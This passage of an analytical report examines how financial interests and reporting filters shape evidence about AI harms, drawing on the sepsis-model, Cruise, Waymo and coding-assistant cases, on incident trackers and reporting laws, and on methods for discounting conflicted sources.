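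The study's sample limits how far its results apply. News coverage concentrates on large companies in English-speaking countries, and five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study also had to exclude 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which is private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

Language models did most of the coding. On 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed with a human coder's at 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but if those 100 had the same mix as the matched incidents, only about nine would have been social system harms, a small sample for the category with the most striking result. Two of the four researchers work at Nokia Bell Labs, the research arm of a listed company, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of listed companies.

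### A hospital alarm for sepsis

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and is hard to recognise early. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, so random guessing would score 50%.

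The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the university's researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 63%. About 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alarm for about 180 of the 1,000, including about 22 who had sepsis, and missed the other 48 or so who had it.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that method, a prediction can count as correct even if a doctor already suspected sepsis, and Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after doctors had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team,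 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had set the alarm threshold too low, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that a hospital would first tune the threshold to its own staff, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. The objection is fair regarding false alarms, since a higher threshold would reduce them. But the choice of threshold can't explain the gap between 63% and 76%, because the area under the curve summarises performance at every threshold.

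The model's accuracy may also depend on the hospital. In other outside tests it scored from 47%, which is worse than a coin toss, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic had an interest in choosing a definition and sites that made the model look good, but it could have chosen both because the data were easy to get.

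Epic's second version, released in 2022, helps to separate these explanations. It addressed some of the criticisms, and hospitals could adjust it with their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's. Epic had claimed 83% to 86%, and the outside figures ran from 82% to 92%. Epic had the same financial interest in both versions, yet the gap disappeared, which suggests that methods caused much of it. Critics' scrutiny may also have made Epic more careful the second time.

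Even an accurate figure can leave out how much work the alerts create for nurses. At the setting Wong and colleagues tested, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital. Epic had given them its accuracy figures in a video call, which most hospital buyers could not consult. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan test.

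### Cruise's crash report and the video

On October 2, 2023, a human driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) describes what the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to cover what happened after the crash, and again left out the dragging. It gave the agency a copy of the video the same day. Ten days after the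 crash, it filed another report without correcting the account.

Differences in definitions can't explain the gap between Cruise's account and the video, because whether the car dragged the woman is a question of fact. A technical fault may excuse the video call, but not the two written reports. The best point in the company's favour is that it handed over the video, which would be odd if it planned to hide the dragging for good. Employees may have thought the video would fill in what they had left out. Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* adds that the state revoked Cruise's permit, and that a California regulator later fined the company $112,500 over allegations that it had covered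 up the incident.

A researcher with only the written reports would have recorded that the car stopped after hitting a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. Raw footage from Cruise's own car corrected that account, much as the patients' forms corrected the published account of Study 329.

Cruise's general safety record also looked different in an outside analysis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares crash rates in San Francisco using mileage and crash data from regulators and companies. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human benchmark, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The choice of benchmark affects this comparison. Two university institutes had estimated human crash rates in a report to Cruise. Both estimates were higher than the crash rate for test cars with a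 safety driver, which was close to the rate for Uber drivers. A higher human rate makes any driverless car look safer, although the institutes' estimates may be higher because they counted more kinds of crash.

### Waymo's figures and the federal crash reports

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, regularly publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. An early one, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put the reduction in injury-causing crashes at 82%, or 841 fewer crashes.

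Outsiders can test these claims because NHTSA requires operators of automated cars to report their crashes, including minor ones that no driver would report to the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, used the reports for 2021 to 2024. Police data on human drivers include only reported crashes, so the researchers had to decide which of the automated cars' crashes a human driver would have reported. They judged that a driver would have reported 22% of 736 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026).

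Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, which covers a longer period. Streetsblog USA (2026) quotes Waymo welcoming the study as confirmation of its own work.

The overall figure combines cities with very different results. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that uneven standards for what drivers report to the police may explain the San Francisco result.

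IIHS could check Waymo's analysis more thoroughly than the raw data behind it. Waymo files its own crash reports, and outside researchers generally take its mileage from its own disclosures. At the human crash rate, Waymo's reported 50 million miles would have produced about 203 reportable crashes, but IIHS counted 64. If Waymo's record were really no better than a human's, the company must have left out about 139 crashes or overstated its mileage more than threefold. Either seems unlikely, especially after prosecutors charged Cruise over a single false report.

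Smaller distortions are more likely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough for a police report, based on the descriptions that all operators write in their federal reports, and compared the results with the tick-box answers on the same forms. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the model classified 18 as not serious enough because the description never mentioned the injury. Of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, it classified 237 as not serious enough, and their descriptions left out the police. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions.

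The operators reported these facts to the agency elsewhere on the form, but anyone who relies on the descriptions will get a milder picture. IIHS classified its crashes by reading the descriptions, so its figure of 64 may be somewhat low, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the injury figures. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, so there were fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. IIHS recognised the problem but could not adjust for it. The close match between Waymo's 82% and IIHS's 81% is therefore weaker evidence of safer driving than it looks, because empty cars improve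 both figures.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on Waymo's crash reports, because the other party in a crash files them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one such comparison, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall. Calculating a claims rate still requires a mileage figure.

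No similar check exists for most of Waymo's competitors. Other operators accounted for 70 of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged reportable, but IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate crash rates for the others. By Milgrom's argument, readers should expect operators that don't disclose their mileage to be less safe than Waymo on average, though some may have driven too few miles for a meaningful rate. The 68% figure applies only to Waymo, which made itself the easiest to check, and shouldn't be quoted as the safety record of driverless cars in general.

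### Two trials of coding assistants

Vendors and outsiders have both tested whether AI helps programmers work faster, and their best-known results point in opposite directions. In a trial run by GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, programmers with the tool took 55% to 56% less time. In a trial published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

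It is tempting to read the difference as the effect of GitHub's interest in selling Copilot. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, reviews 67 sources on AI and programming and explains such contradictions by the kind of task, the age of the code and the programmers' experience. The two trials differed in all three, and in the tools:

| | GitHub's trial | METR's trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
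| Funder's interest | Sells the tool | Sells no coding tool |
| Task | One small, well-defined program, written from scratch | Real changes to large, mature projects |
| Programmers | Hired for the experiment | 16 experienced developers who knew the projects |
| Tool | An early Copilot, which suggested code as they typed | Assistants from early 2025 |
| Result | 55–56% faster | 19% slower |

The two trials differ in five ways, so nobody can say how much of the gap between their results is due to the funder. Suppose AI halves the time for small new programs and adds 15% on mature projects, and a vendor's involvement shifts the result a few points in AI's favor. The trials would then produce roughly the results they did, and the funder would hardly matter. But they would also produce those results if the task made no difference and GitHub's methods were badly skewed. Telling these explanations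 apart would take a GitHub trial on mature projects or a METR trial on small new programs, with the same tool and similar programmers.

Funding doesn't consistently predict the other results in Farrag's review either. Google, which sells AI coding tools, measured a 21% speedup among its own engineers. But Google's 2024 report on software teams linked a 25% rise in the use of AI to a 7.2% fall in the stability of the software they released, a finding unlikely to help it sell those tools. GitClear, which sells measurements of code quality and so benefits when buyers worry about it, predicted that programmers would soon be discarding or rewriting twice as much new code.

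Both trials also used tools much weaker than today's, so neither is a good guide to how much AI helps programmers now. METR's most durable finding may be that the programmers in its trial misjudged their own speed, even though they had no stake in selling the tool. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed, wrongly, that it had sped them up. A vendor that surveys satisfied customers about time saved could therefore report their answers honestly and still publish a false figure.

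## What AI incident trackers record and miss

The studies of securities filings used incident trackers as their outside record, so their comparisons omitted any harm the trackers had missed. Three trackers are widely used: the AI Incident Database; the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three rely mainly on the news to identify harm, but they search it in different ways and use different criteria for treating two stories as the same event.

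### How a story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send it articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most of these people had read about an incident and passed it on. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of submitters had sent in hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors. What the database contains therefore depends a good deal on what a small group happens to read. (Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is one of Mengesha's co-authors, so that analysis is not wholly an outsider's.)

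Editors then decide what to admit. Atherton and McGregor, in the guide they revised in October 2026, ask for at least one source that supports the essential facts, ideally a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Editors normally leave out failed benchmark tests, security demonstrations and service outages unless someone suffered a real loss. They also leave out aggregate claims that nobody can break down into particular events.

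In tracker entries, editors write "allegedly" for an accusation in a pending lawsuit, but state a court's formal finding directly. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the accusations remain allegations. A company that can afford to settle every lawsuit can therefore keep court findings out of its entries.

Tracker editors are not allowed to guess who built a system. If a hospital's chatbot runs on a large company's model and the contract keeps the supplier's name secret, the entry will name the hospital but not the supplier. Incident counts by company are therefore too low for suppliers whose customers don't name them.

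Like the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository contains hundreds of incidents, takes submissions from the public, puts them through editorial review and makes its data freely available, according to Richards and colleagues. AIAAIC also covers controversies, so it may list a dispute over a system even if nobody has shown a specific harm. Richards and colleagues analysed only the AI Incident Database, because its data were better structured, but considered it representative of the core data in both.

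The OECD tracks AI incidents automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label.

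The OECD does not verify the articles its AI incident monitor uses. It gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records, around ten a day and 30 a day, so outsiders can't be sure even of that number.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who finds the stories | Contributors | A commercial news service |
| Who admits them | Human editors | OpenAI's models |
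| Which reports join an existing entry | Any report on the same event, however late | Mostly those from the first four days |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The trackers differ in size partly because they have different rules for merging stories. If the local newspaper reported the methotrexate overdose in March and the patient's daughter sued in November, the AI Incident Database would add the lawsuit story to the March entry. The OECD's monitor would probably open a second entry, because it gathers articles on an event for only four days. A company that fights a long court case could then appear to have caused more incidents than one that settles in a week.

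The OECD also changed its method in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier classifier, which looked for incidents in single sentences from English-language articles. In a test on 245 sentences that described incidents and 94 similar ones that did not, it found 90% of the incident sentences, and 89% of the sentences it flagged were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94. The test doesn't show how many early entries were false, because real news contains far more sentences without incidents, though most are easier to reject than the 94 in the test. The OECD has been relabelling the old entries with the new models. Until it has finished, a jump or dip around November 2024 may only reflect the change in method.

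Even when a tracker's entries are sound, its labels can affect how many harms a researcher finds. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers in the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor listed 600 incidents in the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 that affected workers, though it marked 35% of them as future threats. The AI Incident Database had no label for harms to workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword, read the results and found 57. The keyword "scheduling" returned six incidents, all concerning labour, while "compensation" returned 33, of which 11 concerned labour. Ledford also suspects that the OECD's figures overrepresent entertainment because the Hollywood strikes received so much coverage. A union could cite the OECD's higher count, and an employers' federation the database's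 lower one, to support its view of how often AI hurts workers.

### Who pays for the trackers

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to found. Another nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* announces the Collaborative's partnership with DSRI, an institute that McGregor had helped to start. DSRI belongs to a group best known for testing product safety. The database also lists a board member whose research centre gets its funding from Underwriters Laboratories, part of the same group.

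The AI Incident Database's newest backers sell tools for managing AI risk. In January, Trustible (2026), which makes such software, said it would lead the database's first group of corporate sponsors and build the incident data into its product. The database had told potential sponsors that it reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that its best path to stable funding was to work with companies in governance, risk and compliance.

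The technology companies behind the Partnership on AI gain when AI looks safe, while a seller of risk software gains when its customers are worried. Neither has much influence over a single entry, because anyone can submit a report and the database publishes its admission rules and all its data. Money is more likely to affect which kinds of incident the editors have time to look for, and whether the database keeps running. A researcher could test for a sponsor's influence by comparing the kinds of incident that editors admitted before and after January 2026.

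The database's finances are harder to inspect than its entries. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists the Responsible AI Collaborative with total assets of $1, and another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports the Collaborative's expenses.

The OECD developed its monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity named after the founder of a technology publishing company. The monitor's dependence on OpenAI's models deserves more attention, because when a newspaper accuses ChatGPT of harming someone, a model from the same company helps determine whether the story counts as an incident. Nobody appears to have shown that the models favour their maker, and OpenAI has little reason to tune them for such a small customer. Anyone with the articles could check by replacing "OpenAI" with "Google" in a few hundred of them and seeing whether the labels change.

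### Six places to lose an incident

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a tracker, with losses compounding from one to the next. Somebody has to notice the harm (detection), recognise AI as a cause (attribution), make a record that survives (recording) and get that record to someone who will report it (disclosure). The tracker then has to pick up the report (capture) and judge that it fits the definition of an incident (scope).

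Suppose two companies each cause 1,000 harms. The second works harder to protect itself, and halves the share that gets through attribution, recording and disclosure. The percentages are invented:

| Filter | Share passing, first company | Harms left | Share passing, second company | Harms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 50% | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 40% | 200 | 20% | 100 |
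| Recording | 80% | 160 | 40% | 40 |
| Disclosure | 25% | 40 | 12.5% | 5 |
| Capture | 60% | 24 | 60% | 3 |
| Scope | 67% | 16 | 67% | 2 |

The first company has eight times as many entries as the second, although their records are equally bad. The other three filters removed most of the harms but treated both companies alike, so they did not distort the comparison. A forecaster comparing companies should therefore worry most about filters that one company can influence and another can't, but estimating the total number of harms requires accounting for every filter.

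Most failures to detect harm can be explained without financial motives. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. The harm is spread thinly across applicants, none of whom can afford to pursue it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. But a company can also choose not to look, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised its researchers to do with sensitive data.

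Attribution fails when a doctor doesn't ask about chatbots, or when the company that runs the chatbot blames the user. The company has a financial reason to dispute its part in the harm, and it usually holds the evidence, such as the conversation log.

Companies' financial incentive to limit the evidence is strongest when they decide what to record. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid cataloguing AI harms because a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain the catalogue. Lawsuits eventually opened the tobacco companies' files, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Instead of cataloguing harms, many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "harm". McGregor advises companies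 to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That could make products safer, but it would keep the most detailed records from the public.

Financial interests can most directly affect the public record by preventing disclosure, through a confidentiality clause, a settlement that requires silence, or a newspaper's reluctance to lose an advertiser. Some records stay private for other reasons, such as a patient's privacy or, in terrorism cases, national security.

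Whether a tracker records an incident depends mainly on language, drama and novelty. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented. Coverage can be very incomplete even in a rich, English-speaking country. In an April 2026 draft of their paper, Mengesha and colleagues found four entries in the AI Incident Database for crashes of automated cars in the United States in 2024, and four again in 2025. Between those years, the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA rose from 526 to 975. Many of those crashes were minor and may no longer be newsworthy.

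The language filter can hide a whole kind of harm. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), scammers use similar methods in many countries but impersonate people whom local victims know and trust. An editor who reads only English would miss most of these scams. The company whose voice-cloning tool the scammers used would benefit from their omission without having caused it.

The last filter is scope, which the trackers set themselves. The AI Incident Database's exclusions are defensible, but they mean that it lists no incident for a company whose testing catches a dangerous fault before release, or for one that releases a product with an equally dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

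### Two cases, then 110,025

Even after six filters, a count can still rise because more people are using AI, so Mengesha and colleagues divide the harm by exposure. They begin with a precise question, such as how many people in the United States who use conversational AI for emotional support receive, in a calendar year, responses that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. A language model reads each tracker entry, decides whether it matches the question, and estimates the smallest and largest number of people harmed.

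Their April draft found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 17 for 2025. It estimated that 64 million people in the United States used chatbots for emotional support in 2024, and 88 million in 2025. Recorded cases rose about sixfold, from 0.03 to 0.19 per million users, while the number of users rose by less than half.

Both parts of that calculation are weak. The researchers' rule is to draw no trend from fewer than three matches in a year, so they looked for more in the OECD's monitor. They also had no survey of chatbot use for emotional support, so they substituted the share of Americans who used ChatGPT for learning or entertainment. If use for emotional support grew much faster than use for learning or entertainment, the true rise in harm per user would be smaller.

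In the later version of the paper, the recorded minimum is two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from a few composite reports, each describing many cases. The round 10,000 and 110,000 presumably come from those reports, which would leave 14 to 25 people in ordinary entries. Based on the April draft's estimates of use, harm per user rose five- to ninefold without the composite reports and at least 3,600-fold with them.

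One of the composite reports is based on OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning. This figure doesn't fit the researchers' question because it covers users worldwide and counts people in distress whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly. It would make more sense as a measure of exposure, meaning the number of occasions when a harmful answer could have done the most damage.

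The timing of the disclosure matters as much as its content. If OpenAI had published the estimate in December 2024 and nothing in 2025, the same method would have shown a sharp fall in cases in 2025. If it publishes no estimate for 2026, a reader who trusts the counts will conclude that more than 99% of the harm has disappeared, and may credit OpenAI's new safeguards. A company could exploit this by publishing one large figure with a promise to improve, then publishing later figures only when they are lower. A competitor that never published an estimate would seem to have almost no cases, so the more open company would look worse.

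A forecaster can reduce this distortion by calculating the trend only from sources that reported in both years. That would exclude OpenAI's estimate, which would still be evidence that ordinary entries capture very little.

Better records don't remove the problem of exposure. For automated cars, Mengesha and colleagues took crash numbers from NHTSA's files and based their mileage estimates on figures from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the industry's trade body, and from Waymo. The two versions of their paper read the association's figures differently:

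| | April 2026 draft | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How they read the trade body's figures | Miles in each year | Running total |
| Miles in 2024 | 78 million | 57 million |
| Miles in 2025 | 156 million | 187 million |
| Crash reports, 2024 and 2025 | 526 and 975 | 537 and 1,021 |
| Change in reports per million miles | −7% | −42% |

In both versions, automated cars are becoming safer per mile, but in the first the improvement is so small that rounding in the mileage could account for it. The trade body benefits from high mileage figures because they make crash rates look lower. In this case, an ambiguous figure was enough to change the size of the result without anyone needing to exaggerate.

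### What the news pays attention to

Most public trends in AI incidents lack even a rough estimate of exposure. TIME, for example, wrote that reports of malicious AI use, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. The rise is probably real, since generative AI became far more common and capable in those years. But the figure combines more scams, more people noticing the AI in them, and more reporters looking for them.

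In a January talk, the OECD (2026) reported that AI incidents were rising in number but remained a stable share of all the AI-related events its monitor detected. Incidents were therefore growing no faster than AI news generally. This doesn't show whether AI has become more dangerous per use, because the share is measured against news events, not uses. If use grew tenfold while AI news tripled, a stable share would mean that recorded incidents per use had fallen by 70%.

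The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' share of coverage grows, some themes' share comes and goes, and some themes' share declines. A theme's share can decline while its incidents increase. If privacy made up 100 of 1,000 entries one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share would fall from 10% to 5% while the number of privacy entries rose by half.

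The AI Incident Database analysed its own reports and found that coverage of robot accidents fell sharply after 2018, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. By 2019 journalists had turned towards systems that affect many people, such as software that predicts crime. The fall in coverage does not show that factories had solved their problems with robots.

A shift in press attention affects every company that makes the same product, so it is easier to attribute to journalists' interests than to money. But a company can still benefit from it. If reporters are busy with deepfakes, a maker of hiring software will face fewer questions, and the trackers will record fewer incidents involving its software even if the software hasn't changed.

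### The missing replies

The AI Incident Database began recording official responses in 2023, in the hope that developers would add technical details that news reports leave out. A response is a public, official acknowledgement of an incident by an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. Richards and colleagues found responses to only 48 of the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Even among incidents added since the database began recording responses, 5.8% had one.

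Companies probably reply more often than the entries show. An entry includes a response only if someone submits a suitable document and an editor labels it as one, so a spokesman's sentence near the end of an article may not be recorded. The software company's three-sentence reply about the methotrexate overdose would count as a response only if it directly acknowledged what had happened.

Richards and colleagues found no pattern of companies responding more often when it was clear who was responsible. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses, while deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demands for new laws. They also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI got fuller responses, such as formal investigations, than individual users did. This could be because companies care more about a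 large customer than about one user, but 48 cases are too few to establish the difference.

Because the figure is low, a missing response is weak evidence that a company accepted the allegation or avoided it. The trackers mostly preserve what accusers, reporters and officials said, so a company can easily object later that its side is missing from the record.

### What the law makes companies report

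A legal duty to report could replace disclosure, the weakest filter. Few such duties exist for AI, and only one of the main ones produces data the public can use.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Does the public see it? | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 or later |
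| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control | No, except for anonymised yearly summaries | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A similar list | No duty to publish | From January 2027 |
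| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated cars | Crashes above set thresholds | Yes, though companies can withhold some details | Since 2021 |

Mengesha and colleagues criticise the European rules because reports go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Until the reporting duty for high-risk systems applies, a forecaster can infer nothing from the absence of reports about them.

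The two American state laws cover only a few companies and the most serious events. California's law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The methotrexate overdose and almost everything else in the trackers fall far below that threshold. If these laws work as intended, officials will learn about rare disasters and near disasters, but the news will remain the main public source on everyday harm.

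Under the crash-reporting order, companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and there was, for instance, a death, a hospital admission, an airbag deployment or enough property damage. Because NHTSA publishes the reports, outsiders could check both Waymo's safety claims and the operators' descriptions of their crashes. The data still need cleaning, as NHTSA warns that two companies may report the same crash and that first reports may be incomplete.

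New laws will also distort the trends. If a regulator starts publishing reports in 2027, recorded incidents will jump even if harm does not increase, much as they did when OpenAI published its estimate. A forecaster would need to keep the new reports in a separate series, or find out how many the news would have covered anyway.

McGregor doubts that governments will soon collect reports of AI harms in general, because powerful companies will resist a public list that plaintiffs can use against them. He suggests starting with security incidents, such as hackers taking over an AI system, because governments have decades of experience sharing such information and companies object to it less. A bill before the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting.

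Starting with security is probably easier politically, but it would make the official record selective. Companies object less to reporting security incidents partly because they are often the victims. The harms that McGregor expects them to resist reporting fall on others, and the company may have to pay for them. The official list would therefore grow fastest in the areas where companies have least to lose from reporting, and their securities filings have the same slant.

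## How to discount and combine sources with conflicts of interest

Trackers, company filings and news reports all leave out harms, and the omissions often benefit whoever was able to make them. A forecaster who still has to estimate, for example, the probability that a hospital chatbot has a dosing fault can work through six steps.

1. Trace each report to its origin, and count the origins. Shared quotations and identical figures usually give away a common source. Suppose one patient's account justifies doubling the odds of a fault, which takes a forecaster from 20% to 33%. If ten outlets repeat the account and the forecaster doubles the odds for each article, the answer comes out at 99.6%.
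2. List the financial ties of each origin, in both directions. A lawsuit, a grant from a campaign group or a wish for regulation belongs on the list as much as an advertising contract does. Add dates, because a payment agreed after a report appeared can't have shaped it unless the parties were already talking.
3. Ask how probable the report would be if the claim were false, and compare that with its probability if the claim were true. A tie should affect the estimate only by changing these two figures.
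4. Weigh silence by asking whether the source would have known and would have published by now. A newspaper that never looked provides no evidence, and newspapers that share an advertiser may count as one.
5. Look for a source with the opposite interest, or one with a legal duty to report.
6. Give a range, or decline to give a number.

Insurers are a promising source for the fifth step. They profit from estimating harm accurately, because an insurer pays too many claims if it underestimates harm and loses customers if it overestimates it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers pool their policyholders' AI incidents in a shared database and require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. It also proposes that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

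Insurers can't currently supply much of this evidence. Most AI risk falls under general cyber and liability policies that weren't written for AI, so an insurer may pay for an AI failure without recording it as one. The proposal also has conflicts of interest. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and gains if businesses feel they need cover, and the co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

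For the last step, analysts can use the four tiers of evidence in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert judgement, and abstention. An analyst abstains when the experts can't agree, or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. If an estimate of 200 injuries could be wrong by a factor of three, the true number could be anywhere from 67 to 600, so a rise to 300 the next year would be too small to interpret. Trends can be more reliable than totals if the bias stays constant. For example, a tracker that catches 5% of incidents every year will get the growth rate right, even though its total is far too low.

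### Why the drug evidence gives no fixed discount

The Cochrane reviewers found that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to favour the product. That ratio is compatible with very different discounts, so it doesn't establish a standard penalty for company funding that could replace the third step.

Suppose half of the products in a category work, and an independent study is favourable for 70% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. Among 100 products, 35 that work and 15 that don't would get a favourable result. A reader who sees a favourable result should therefore raise the probability that the product works from 50% to 70%.

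Company funding increases the number of favourable results from 50 to 63.5. If the increase is proportional for products that work and products that fail, they produce 44.5 and 19 favourable results, and a favourable result still means a 70% chance that the product works. If all the extra results come from products that fail, the numbers are 35 and 28.5, and the chance is only 55%. The extra results could also all come from products that work, perhaps because companies run larger trials that detect real benefits.

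A fourth possibility is that the studies are no different but the companies choose better products to test. About 84% of the products would then have to work to produce the same ratio.

| What company funding changes | Favourable if the product works | Favourable if it fails | Probability it works after a favourable result | After an unfavourable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (independent study) | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
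| Raises both rates in proportion | 89% | 38% | 70% | 15% |
| Helps only products that fail | 70% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| Helps only products that work | 97% | 30% | 76% | 4% |
| Companies test better products | 70% | 30% | 92% | 69% |

A single ratio of 1.27 is therefore consistent with any answer from 55% to 92%, and the right adjustment may be upwards. The last column shows that an admission against interest can be weaker evidence than an independent bad result. In the third row, the company's bad result lowers the probability less because its results now differ so little between failures and successes.

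Selective publication can also produce a ratio of 1.27. This would happen if a company ran one study of each product and shelved 43% of the unfavourable studies, whether or not the product worked. Each favourable study it published would be as informative as an independent one, but counting the studies on each side would be misleading. If the company instead tested each product three times and published only the best result, 97% of the products that work and 66% of those that don't would have a favourable study. Reading one would then raise the probability that the product works only to 60%.

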